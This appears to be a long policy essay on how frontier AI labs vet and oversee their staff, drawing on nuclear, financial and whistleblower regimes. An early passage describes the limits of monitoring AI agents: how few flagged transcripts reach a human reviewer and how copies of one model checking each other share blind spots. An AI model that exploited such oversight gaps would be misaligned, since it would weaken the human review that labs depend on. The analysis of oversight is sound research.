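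Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" about 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) gives more detail. "Leading" a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while people supervise, and Claude did none of the work entirely on its own. To make the estimate, Anthropic listed research tasks from its internal records and had Claude rate how automated each one was. Outsiders have little to compare this with. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, notes that evidence on such automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

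The change weakens the case that hiring ensures diligence. An engineer who read every line of her code in 2024 can't read 45 times as much today, however conscientious she is. Her care now shows mainly in how she instructs the AI systems and which of their results she checks.

At the same time, more depends on the few people who supervise. Anthropic's monitoring software blocked about 0.002% of the more than one billion decisions that its AI agents made in August, or roughly 20,000 actions. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer. If a reviewer chose to ignore an embarrassing transcript, another person would probably never see it.

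Hiring for integrity is more useful for a small group like this than for a whole workforce. Suppose five people read the transcripts and the base rate of serious breaches is 5%. Without screening, the chance that at least one of the five would commit a serious breach is 23%. If the lab picked them from the top-scoring tenth on a test with a correlation of .32, the chance would be 5%. A lab could also choose them from staff whose work it has watched for years, which is better evidence than any test given to an applicant.

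No hiring test measures the conduct of the AI agents. If the agents also check one another's work, treating their checks as independent would overstate the chance of catching a problem. Ten copies of one model have the same training and are likely to have the same blind spots, whereas ten employees differ in background, temperament and loyalties. If each copy would flag a particular problem 30% of the time, and they nearly always agree, the chance that at least one flags it is close to 30%, rather than the 97% expected if they were independent.

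## How nuclear plants, finance and AI labs vet people now

Employers in dangerous or heavily regulated industries rarely rely on a hiring test alone. They also check backgrounds, continue to observe staff, and limit what one person can do unaided. Security specialists call this personnel security, and they distinguish checks made before someone gets access from those made afterwards.

Checks after hiring matter at least as much as those before it. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reports that most known insiders, people who abuse the access their employer gave them, turned to harmful acts after they joined. Fewer took the job intending harm, although skilled infiltrators may be the least likely to get caught. A check at hiring can't find a debt, grievance or foreign contact that arises later.

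Martin and Mercer also warn that many of the field's customs have little empirical evidence behind them. A decades-old regulatory requirement is therefore weak evidence that the required check works.

### Access to US nuclear power plants

Operators of US nuclear plants must vet everyone who can enter the protected parts of a plant without an escort, and anyone who could affect its safety remotely through a computer. The vetting must provide "high assurance" that these people are trustworthy and reliable, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*.

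Before granting access, a nuclear plant's operator confirms the applicant's identity and checks criminal and credit records. It questions employers from the past three years and speaks to people who know the applicant but are not close relatives or housemates. If a former employer doesn't answer within three business days, the operator must record this and find another source. The operator can deny access solely because an applicant falsified their history or hid an earlier refusal of access. This is a small but direct test of honesty, because the operator can compare the applicant's answers with the facts.

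Applicants also take a psychological test, but it screens for disturbed personality or mental illness, so a mentally healthy person who is willing to falsify an inspection record could easily pass. A score beyond a preset threshold leads to an interview with a psychologist or psychiatrist instead of automatic rejection. The National Research Council thought agencies should treat a failed polygraph the same way.

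After that, everyone with access must learn to recognize worrying behavior, pass an exam on it, take a refresher each year, and report their own arrests and any concerns about colleagues. At least every 31 days, a manager must re-approve the list of people allowed into the most sensitive areas, keeping only those who still need to go in.

Nuclear plants share what they learn about applicants, so someone refused by one plant can't enter another, even under escort, without going through the whole process again. Applicants may correct errors in their files, learn why an operator refused them, and ask for an independent internal review. The staff who make these decisions also go through vetting, and the program needs an audit about every two years.

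### The Human Reliability Program

The US Energy Department has a stricter regime for people who work with nuclear weapons or with large quantities of material that could be made into one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* defines reliability as a person's ability to "adhere to security and safety rules and regulations". That is close to half of what integrity means for an AI lab. The other half is truthfulness, and supervisors in the program must also look out for signs of deceit.

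| | Nuclear power plants | Human Reliability Program |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological test | Before access, then every five years in critical jobs | Before certification, then every third year |
| Interview with a psychologist | If the test raises a concern or the job is critical | Every year |
| Supervisor's review | Every year | Every year |
| Security checks | Criminal and credit records every five years, or three in critical jobs | Security file every year |
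| Drug tests | At the start, then at random | At the start, then at random at least once a year |
| Duty to report concerns about colleagues | Yes | Yes |

Certification lasts at most a year, and managers must resolve any doubt against the employee. But when they temporarily remove someone while they look into a concern, the removal is not a finding of unfitness under the rule and is not in itself a reason to cut pay. This probably makes reporting easier, because an engineer who is worried about a friend may be more willing to speak up if the likely result is two weeks on other duties rather than dismissal.

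Before adding a job to the program, managers must also analyze whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the addition unnecessary, and must adopt those controls where practicable. A lab that followed the same order would first reduce the number of people with access to its model weights and then vet those who remain.

### Rules that require two people

The US military and the Energy Department apply a two-person rule to nuclear weapons, though neither of these regulations contains one. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each member of the pair must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

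The earlier example shows how much this reduces the risk. Suppose again that 50 people have access and that 5% of applicants would commit a serious breach. If the lab randomly divides the 50 into 25 fixed pairs, a breach requires both people in a pair to be willing. The chance of at least one such pair is 1 − (1 − .05²)²⁵, or about 6%.

| What a breach requires | No screening | Hiring only the top-scoring tenth, r = .32 |
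|---|---|---|
| One willing person | 92% | 41% |
| Any two willing people among the 50 | 72% | 10% |
| Two willing people in the same fixed pair | 6% | 0.3% |

The middle row assumes that willing people at a lab can find each other and arrange to work together. Approaching the wrong colleague could expose the plan, so the true figure probably lies between the two lower rows. A two-person rule with no screening may therefore protect model weights better than the best screening does without the rule. Screening also helps more once the rule exists, because it makes both members of the pair less likely to be willing.

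The calculation assumes that the second person pays attention. An engineer who approves a colleague's changes without reading them adds nothing.

### Failures among vetted staff

Nuclear plant operators are not allowed to exempt half their staff from the checks, so nobody can run an experiment to measure how much the checks help. Known sabotage at American plants is rare, but it might be rare even without the checks. The known failures of the checks are more informative.

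In 2007 a guard at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania filmed colleagues sleeping on duty, and the video made the problem public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had received a warning months earlier and passed it to the plant's operator, Exelon, which reported that it could not confirm the claim. The guards had all passed the vetting checks and had a duty to report one another.

The case of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is closer to what worries outsiders about AI labs. In late 2001 the commission wanted the plant to shut down by the end of the year for an inspection of the reactor's lid. Employees of the owner, FirstEnergy, helped win a delay until February by overstating how thoroughly they had inspected the lid before. After the shutdown, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. Juries convicted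 two employees over the misleading statements, and FirstEnergy paid $28 million. Their background checks had looked for saboteurs and unstable people, not for employees who might mislead a regulator to keep a plant running.

The US Air Force requires officers who launch nuclear missiles to take part in a similar reliability program. In January 2014 it suspended 92 launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, nearly half of those at the base, for cheating on a proficiency test or knowing about it. The pass mark was 90%, but officers believed they needed perfect scores to be promoted. The Air Force secretary, Deborah Lee James, blamed a climate of fear. Investigators found the cheating by chance during a drug inquiry. The duty to report colleagues had failed because so many of them were involved.

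*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, 2014) draws a similar lesson from a wider set of cases, warning organizations not to assume that background checks will solve the problem. A few months later, in August 2014, someone with access to the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium wrecked a turbine by draining its lubricating oil. Investigators had still not named a culprit years later.

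In June, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed loosening some of these requirements. It would randomly test most plant employees for drugs less often, though it describes random testing as a major part of its program. It would also drop parts of the access checks that it considers too costly for the security they add, and let new plants start the full program when they first load fuel into the reactor instead of when the fuel arrives. The whole package, which covers much more than vetting, would save an estimated $45 million to $52 million a year.

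A rule from the Department of Energy (2026) would make the Human Reliability Program's regulations expire after five years unless officials renew them. The rule was due to take effect in July unless it drew significant objections. The department gave these regulations five years, rather than the one year it gave many others, because the program protects people and materials.

The savings from such changes are easy to count, but the breaches that vetting prevents go unrecorded. A voluntary program at an AI lab would face the same pressure to save money, with no regulator to resist it.

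### Senior managers in British finance

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime covers people whom hiring tests usually miss. It began with banks in March 2016 and reached most other financial firms by the end of 2019. Parliament created it after regulators found it hard to hold individual executives responsible for the financial crisis and the rigging of Libor, a benchmark interest rate.

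Senior managers need a regulator's approval before they start. Each has a written statement of their responsibilities, and the regulator can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. For staff below them whose work could seriously harm customers or the firm, the employer must certify every year that they are fit and proper, which covers honesty and reputation, competence, and financial soundness. Nearly everyone else in the firm, apart from support staff such as caterers, must follow conduct rules that include acting with integrity.

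The employer must also obtain regulatory references from everyone who employed the candidate in the past six years. A former employer must disclose breaches of the conduct rules that led to discipline, and any finding that the person was not fit and proper. If it later learns something that would have changed the reference, it must send a correction. American employers often confirm only a job title and dates, for fear of a lawsuit.

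The equivalent for a frontier lab would be a named executive who answers for each safety commitment. Under such a regime, an outsider could have asked which OpenAI executive was responsible for notifying Australia of the Medicare breach.

The evidence that the regime works is mostly opinion. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, evaluated the regime in 2020, large majorities of firms said it had improved behavior. But they were answering their own regulator, and any improvement over earlier years could also come from the other reforms made since the crisis.

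One prominent case suggests both the regime's reach and its limits. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticizing a senior hire. Regulators fined him about £642,000 in 2018, but they did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job. In 2023, after he had left the bank, the Financial Conduct Authority banned him from senior roles for approving a letter that misdescribed his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025.

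The British government has been loosening its rules too. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed taking the certification requirements out of legislation so that regulators could replace them with lighter ones.

### Past misconduct among financial advisers

References are useful only if past misconduct predicts future misconduct. The best evidence comes from the United States, where a public database lists customer complaints, regulatory actions and dismissals for every registered financial adviser. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses these records to follow all of the advisers from 2005 to 2015.

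About 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the figure was over 15%. Advisers with a record were five times as likely to commit new misconduct as the average adviser. The record is hard for an applicant to fake, unlike answers to a questionnaire.

If the 7% of advisers with a record offend at five times the average rate, they account for about 35% of new misconduct. The other 65% comes from advisers with clean records, so expelling everyone with a record would not prevent most new misconduct. Fewer than one adviser in a hundred commits recorded misconduct in a given year, so even at five times that rate, more than 95% of those with a record will have no new case in the next year. Expressed as a validity coefficient, the fivefold difference is only about .1.

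About half of the financial advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and 44% of those found work at another advisory firm within a year. The firms that hired them tended to already employ more past offenders. A lax firm can therefore collect advisers whom stricter firms dismissed, even though misconduct records are public.

Such hiring also affects colleagues. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) studied mergers between advisory firms, which gave advisers new colleagues they had not chosen. Advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if a new colleague had a history of it. This is some of the clearest evidence that one bad hire can lead to misconduct by others.

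Records can be biased, though. In a later study, *When Harry Fired Sally*, Egan, Matvos and Seru found that after misconduct women were 20% more likely than men to lose their jobs and 30% less likely to find new ones. An employer that relied on dismissals instead of the underlying incidents would have underestimated women's honesty.

AI labs have no such database, and a bad one could be worse than none. Under rules like Britain's, OpenAI might have had to tell the next employers of the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Under rules like the nuclear plants', other labs would have had to keep the researchers out until they passed a full investigation. Unless someone outside OpenAI could judge the dismissals, a shared record would spread OpenAI's version of a disputed event.

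### What labs ask applicants

Frontier labs publish little about how they judge character. OpenAI has told candidates in its public interview guide that it values collaboration, clear communication, openness to feedback, and alignment with its mission and values. Anthropic has published a list of company values, including putting the mission first, and its candidates report a separate interview about culture.

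These criteria only partly concern integrity. Openness to feedback may help people admit mistakes, but agreement with the mission is weak evidence that someone will follow rules. Neither company appears to have published its rating scales or any comparison of interview scores with later conduct. There is also no reason to think an interview about culture predicts honesty better than any other interview.

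Anthropic's experience with its own applicants shows how hard it is to enforce honesty. In early 2025 it asked them not to use AI assistants when writing their applications. It had no reliable way to catch those who did, so applicants who obeyed were at a disadvantage. The company relaxed the rule later that year.

The standard commercial background check covers only criminal records and past employment, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. It can expose an invented job or a fraud conviction, but it won't reveal that a candidate quietly dropped bad results at her last company, because no court or public register recorded it.

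### Insider-risk teams

Labs have put far more visible effort into catching spies. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) cites figures from Revelio Labs, a recruitment-data company, on openings for jobs that deal with insider threats. Anthropic had 9 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026. OpenAI's rose from 9 to 22 in the last year. Both companies have also grown quickly, so part of the increase would have happened anyway.

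The requirements have risen too. In early 2024, OpenAI asked for at least three years' experience when hiring an insider-risk investigator. In a recent advertisement for a senior investigator, it asked for eight years and a US government security clearance. Anthropic's investigators follow up technical alerts and conduct sensitive interviews with staff.

Many of the recruits come from intelligence agencies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community to watch for risks among its own staff. Anthropic told the newspaper that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected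 more to do so. It also warned that foreign states and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

The charges against the OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan suggest that these defenses address a real danger. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. The paper proposes that labs summarize their background checks in risk reports.

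An investigator looking for spies also has little reason to notice an engineer who reruns a failed test until it passes, because that engineer is loyal, has no foreign contacts and sends nothing outside the company. The investigator is most likely to notice someone who talks often to outsiders, who could be a spy or an employee whose job is to work with external evaluators. The inquiry that ended in the three OpenAI dismissals began as a search for a leak.

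Nuclear plants run the same risk, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission forbids plant operators to punish employees for bringing it safety concerns, so a worker who talks to the regulator has legal protection. A lab that expands its insider-risk team without a similar rule may make honest staff more cautious about talking to auditors.

### Vetting by level of access

Most proposals for AI labs scale the checks to the harm a person could do. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, has five levels. Checks range from a baseline for ordinary staff to interviews with the candidate and verified referees at the top two levels. Monitoring and obligations also increase with each level, and people at the highest level may enter the most secure areas only in pairs. The standard describes this as the closest that private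 companies can feasibly get to government clearances, and says that labs may need the government's help to go further.

One reason to use levels of vetting is that intrusive checks wrongly flag some honest people. If a deep investigation raised a false alarm about 5% of them, a lab that investigated all 2,000 of its employees would wrongly suspect about 100. If it investigated only the 50 who can reach the model weights, it would wrongly suspect two or three and could look into each case carefully. Gekker and colleagues add that overly restrictive vetting can slow research and put off talented recruits.

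Vetting levels work only if they match the access people actually have. Martin and Mercer note that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. Jasmine Wang describes an innocent case at OpenAI, where she was left with access to an executive's email. A monthly access review, like the one for sensitive areas of nuclear plants, should have caught it.

These levels have a more basic weakness for anyone relying on safety commitments, because they measure access to models and infrastructure. A tester who decides whether a model passes may not need access to its weights, and a director who signs a risk report may never log in to the system. Either could break a commitment by making a false statement and still rank low for vetting. The Human Reliability Program avoids this problem by letting managers nominate any job that could cause unacceptable damage. A lab could do the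 same for jobs in which one person's statement decides whether a model is judged safe to release.

### Nationality

Some US officials have favored a simpler filter, nationality. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and its foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which recounts the episode, argues against excluding people by nationality.

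Its main argument is that a ban on foreign nationals would remove a large share of the field and give China an opportunity to recruit the people excluded. As of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, though many of them are now citizens and the ban would not affect them.

It also argues that a person's conduct is better evidence than a passport. US defense export rules already work this way in one respect. They let certain foreign companies share controlled information with staff of other nationalities if the companies screen those staff for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern, such as regular travel, business ties, or continuing contact with a government's agents.

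The strongest argument for excluding people by nationality is that some governments put pressure on their citizens abroad, often through relatives, so someone with no suspicious contacts today may be threatened later. That risk is a reason to repeat the checks and give employees a safe way to report being approached. It supports exclusion only if the lab can do neither. Nationality also has no bearing on the failures at Davis-Besse or Malmstrom.

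Even after vetting, some jobs require a license for foreign employees, because releasing controlled technology to them counts as an export to their country. US policy is to refuse licenses for defense-related data for Chinese nationals. Just Security expects labs to keep some employees away from tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model, while letting them do other work.

### California's limits on background checks

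Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act covers reports on a person's character and background that an employer buys from an outside investigator. The employer must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission, and offer a copy of the report.

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the US Senate that these requirements can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because the candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. A candidate who is a spy would learn from it what investigators know and perhaps how they found out.

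The objection is much weaker for integrity. If a former colleague says that a candidate falsified a result, the candidate ought to be able to see and answer the accusation, particularly when only a few companies could employ her. US nuclear plants, which run one of the most demanding vetting systems in private industry, already ask applicants for consent and let them correct their files.

A 1988 US law rules out polygraphs for most jobs at a lab, though Huxiu reports that the security chief of Verkada, a former US official, advises companies with national security work to use them where necessary.

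Federal help might get around the California problem. In early June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies to protect their most advanced models, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive information to itself and send the lab only a recommendation about access. Congress could instead override the state's procedural rules for a narrow set of sensitive jobs.

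If an agency gives a recommendation without reasons, the lab can't check it and a rejected candidate can't contest it, so an error could follow her to every company that uses the same agency. The nuclear rules let operators withhold an informant's name but require them to give reasons to anyone they refuse access. A similar compromise for AI labs would protect most sources and let candidates respond to the reasons for their rejection.

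## How outsiders could check a lab's claims about its staff

Labs vet their staff in private, so outsiders mostly have to take a lab's word that its people are honest. Four levels of evidence could test that claim: how the lab hires, whether its hiring method predicts conduct at the lab, how staff behave after they join, and what outsiders learn through channels the lab doesn't control. A lab can easily describe its hiring process in a flattering way, but it has much less influence over what an employee tells a regulator.

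### The hiring process

An auditor could check a lab's hiring process in a few weeks by reading the questions, the scoring rules and a sample of scored interviews. The public could see a summary at most, because published questions would help candidates prepare.

The main professional standard in the United States is the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, which the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology last revised in 2018. An employer that follows it analyzes the job, defines the outcome it wants to predict, gathers evidence that scores relate to that outcome, and writes a report detailed enough for another specialist to judge. Evidence from other employers can count if the jobs and applicants are similar enough. A lab would struggle to use such evidence, since most research on integrity tests comes from retail and other service jobs.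 Nobody certifies compliance with the standard, so outsiders would need the report to check a lab's claim that it followed the standard.

Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978 to enforce laws against job discrimination. If a hiring method rejects one sex or ethnic group much more often than another, the employer must show that the method is valid. As a rule of thumb, this applies when one group's hiring rate is less than four-fifths of another's. If a lab hired 10% of male applicants and 7% of female applicants, the women's rate would be 70% of the men's, so the lab would need evidence that its method is valid. A test publisher's reputation or sales literature doesn't count as evidence. An employer also can't justify a measure of a personal trait just by showing that the questions resemble the job, so a lab would need data linking integrity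 scores to conduct.

Federal agencies have largely stopped pressing employers for such evidence. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give low priority to cases of unintentional discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close complaints that alleged only that kind of discrimination. The order did not repeal the underlying statute, so rejected applicants can still sue. Even full enforcement of the guidelines would not expose a worthless integrity test that rejects every group at similar rates, because the employer would not have to show that the test works.

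The share of staff screened is the easiest figure to misrepresent. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees and has screened 1,960 of them, or 98%. If 20 of the 40 unscreened employees are founders, early engineers and executives among the 50 people with access to model weights, only 60% of that group has been screened. An auditor should take the list of people with access, including contractors, from the lab's access-control system and compare it with the list of people screened. The board would have to assess executives already in post, because a chief executive's subordinates can't credibly fail their own boss.

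A lab can also follow the written procedure but have interviewers give high marks to people it has already decided to hire. An auditor could catch this by rescoring a random sample of recorded answers without knowing who got the job. If the auditor's scores match the lab's for rejected candidates but are lower for those it hired, the interviewers probably inflated the hired candidates' scores.

All of this shows only that a lab uses the method it describes. An interview could be useless even if the lab gives it to everyone in the same way.

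### A validation study inside the lab

To find out whether its method works, a lab has to compare candidates' scores with their later conduct. This is a local validation study. The earlier estimate of about 350 hires for a correlation of .15 comes from the formula

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r))²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detecting a real correlation. The function arctanh rescales correlations so that chance errors follow a bell curve. For *r* = .15, arctanh(*r*) is .151, so the fraction is about 18.5 and its square is about 344. Adding 3 gives the number of hires the lab needs, about 347.

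That figure assumes that the lab measures conduct accurately and ignores the scores when it hires. Other conditions raise it.

| What the lab studies, if the true correlation is .15 | Hires needed |
|---|---|
| Conduct, measured accurately | 350 |
| Conduct, as rated by one supervisor (reliability .52) | 670 |
| Conduct, measured accurately, after hiring only the better-scoring half | 940 |
| A breach that 5% of hires commit | 1,550 |
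| A breach that 1% of hires commit | 4,900 |
| A breach that 0.1% of hires commit | 31,000 |
| A breach that 5% commit, if the lab detects one in ten | 16,000 |

The figures for breaches use the bell-curve model from the earlier calculations. They are large because nearly all the information comes from the few people who offend. At base rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1%, the study would need roughly 80, 50 and 30 offenders, respectively. A lab could therefore prove that its interview predicts weight theft only after dozens of employees had stolen weights.

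Local validation is therefore realistic only for everyday diligence, such as whether an engineer's test results hold up when someone else reruns them. Even then, a team that hires 30 testers a year would need almost 12 years to reach 347 testers. Five labs hiring at that rate could reach the same total in a little over two years if they asked the same questions and measured conduct in the same way.

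A positive result is also imprecise. If a study of 347 hires finds *r* = .15, the data are consistent with a true correlation from about .05 to .25. A study of 50 hires would fail to detect a true correlation of .15 more than four times in five, so a lab that finds nothing in a small sample hasn't shown that its interview is useless.

An auditor or regulator would need the underlying data to rule out selective reporting. Suppose a lab compares a worthless integrity test with 20 separate outcomes, such as lateness, peer ratings and code errors. It has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant correlation in the direction it hopes for, and it could publish only that one. It could also run the study through its lawyers, claim legal privilege over the results, and waive the privilege only if the results are flattering. The lab could prevent both by giving an auditor the scores and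 a plan naming the outcome before anyone measures that outcome.

### Conduct after hiring

Evidence about what staff do reflects the whole workplace, including the managers and deadlines that influence people after they join. Outsiders relying on a safety commitment care about this combined effect, but they cannot isolate hiring's contribution to it.

Counts of violations and reports are ambiguous because honest teams report more. An auditor could learn more by tracing what happened to each internal report, including how long the lab took to answer, whether someone other than the person complained about made the decision, and what changed. She could also check whether people who reported problems were more likely than similar colleagues to have left or lost responsibilities a year later. A lab could make these results look better by classifying awkward reports as something else, so she would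 need to sample the emails and chats where people usually first raise concerns.

Surveys can reach people who never filed a report, provided that an outside firm runs them and keeps the answers. Staff may still fear identification, particularly on small teams. A technique called randomized response reduces that fear, using the same arithmetic as the die-roll experiments on cheating. The survey asks whether the respondent has seen a colleague misreport a safety test in the past year. Everyone rolls a die in private. Those who roll a one answer yes, and the rest answer truthfully, so no single yes incriminates anyone. If *d* is the share of staff who have seen misreporting, then

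share who say yes = 1/6 + 5/6 × d

If 50 of 200 people say yes, the estimate of *d* is 10%, give or take about 7 points. The privacy makes this estimate less precise, and it is probably too low because some people will say no whatever they roll.

A survey's response rate matters as much as its answers. If 60% of staff reply to an ordinary survey and 5% of those report misconduct, the true share among all staff could be from 3% to 43%, depending on the 40% who didn't reply.

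Former staff have less to fear from talking, unless they have signed away the right to do so, as OpenAI asked departing staff to do until May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Outsiders who conduct exit interviews should therefore read the departure contracts first. They should also interview everyone who leaves a safety job, since people who volunteer are likely to be the angriest.

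Police forces sometimes test officers' integrity by having an investigator hand them a "lost" wallet full of cash and check whether all of it reaches the evidence room. New York's police department has run such tests since the 1990s. At a lab, an auditor could add a model with a known dangerous ability to the queue of routine evaluations and check whether the written report mentions it. She could also submit an invented concern to the lab's anonymous reporting channel and measure how long a response takes.

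If staff report all 20 planted failures, an outsider can be 95% confident that the staff would miss or hide fewer than 14% of such failures. Lowering that limit to below 5% takes 59 planted failures without a miss, and lowering it to below 1% takes 299. Planted failures can therefore support a claim about diligence, but they can't show that none of 50 people would sell model weights.

Someone inside the lab has to help arrange a planted failure and could warn colleagues, so perhaps only one board member should know. A planted failure also lacks the pressure of a real one unless it arrives shortly before a launch. But if engineers can't tell which failures are planted, their safest course is to report them all. The main drawback is that staff may lose trust in the company and stop admitting mistakes if they feel it is trying to trap them, so it would be wise to publish results by team and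 punish nobody for missing a planted failure.

### Confidential reports to regulators

Some of this evidence is too sensitive to publish, because a public account of how a lab vets people and watches for theft would help a malicious insider evade both. In April 2026 Oscar Delaney and colleagues, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that labs send such evidence to regulators in a confidential annex.

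The proposal sorts evidence about insiders into means, motive and opportunity. On motive, a lab would describe its background checks for high-risk jobs and report cases in which employees or contractors broke security rules, whether or not they meant harm. It would also explain how it handles worrying behavior and, where privacy law allows, report how many people it flagged. On opportunity, it would report roughly how many people have each type of access, including access to model versions with weaker safety filters, and whether staff have a confidential channel to use if someone pressures them.

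The lab would update the regulator every three months, and within 14 days if a change undermined its earlier argument that the model was safe. It would also have to present the strongest counterarguments to its conclusions and explain any evidence it left out. These rules would make selective reporting harder, because the regulator could ask about gaps the lab had to acknowledge.

The count of flagged staff is the weakest part of the proposal. Delaney and colleagues treat a low count as evidence of safety when vetting is thorough and deterrence is strong. But the count can also be low because the insider-risk team misses problems, and a lab that knows regulators want a low count has a reason not to look for them. The count would be more informative alongside a test of the team, such as how many staged thefts it detected.

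The proposal also focuses on people who misuse, steal or sabotage models, so the annex would probably miss a loyal engineer who changes a failed test result to a pass, as would the labs' insider-risk teams.

Delaney and colleagues concede that vetting cannot remove the risk, and they cite Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company said its security standard could not defend against sophisticated insiders. They add that reports are useful only if regulators have the capacity to assess them.

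### Whistleblowers and independent auditors

Every kind of evidence discussed so far depends on the lab's cooperation. Protected whistleblowers and auditors who can talk to any employee alone depend on it less. One documented report of a skipped test can disprove a lab's claim that it runs every test it promised, although the absence of reports proves little.

Whistleblowers can be wrong or have grudges, so someone has to investigate what they report. Labs can also discourage them without openly retaliating. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and even if the company is telling the truth, other employees may conclude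 that speaking up is dangerous.

An auditor with direct access to staff can look for problems without waiting for someone to report them. Suppose that 12 of a lab's 120 evaluators know of a falsified test. If the auditor picks 20 evaluators at random, she has a 90% chance of interviewing at least one of the 12. If each of the 12 has a 30% chance of telling her in an interview, her overall chance of hearing about it is about 46%. If the lab chooses the 20, the chance could be zero. She would therefore need the full staff list, private interviews without managers or company lawyers, and a written promise from the lab that employees may answer her.

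The White House accord provides for an external auditor but sets out no such terms. The OpenAI dismissals show what can happen when staff and their employer disagree about how much an outside evaluator may be told. Koch and his co-authors point out that under voluntary rules a company shares only what it wants to, and that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it.

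### Rules in California, New York and the EU

California has gone furthest in protecting lab staff who report concerns. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) summarizes the act's main provisions. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, and who report it to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers or authorized investigators. Employers must notify staff of these rights in writing every year and have them acknowledge the notice.

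Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, according to the official digest that CalMatters reproduces, and successful plaintiffs can recover attorney's fees. The lab must send the person who made the report monthly updates and brief its directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. That rule addresses disputes in which each side gives a different reason for a firing.

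SB 53's whistleblower protections have large gaps. The law protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who overhears something may not be covered. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. Sayidali and colleagues object to the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) still credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring employers to tell staff about their rights.

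SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover what staff tell outside evaluators. An engineer who told METR about a falsified test would have to rely on her contract or some other law for protection.

The law also applies to few companies. A frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large one also has over $500 million in annual revenue. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. OpenAI was therefore the only company clearly required to run the anonymous channel at that time.

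SB 53 gives outsiders one indirect way to check claims about staff. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish and must not make materially false statements about their compliance. If a lab described its staff vetting in its framework, the attorney general could therefore hold it to an otherwise voluntary claim. But the law sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a cautious lab may leave vetting out.

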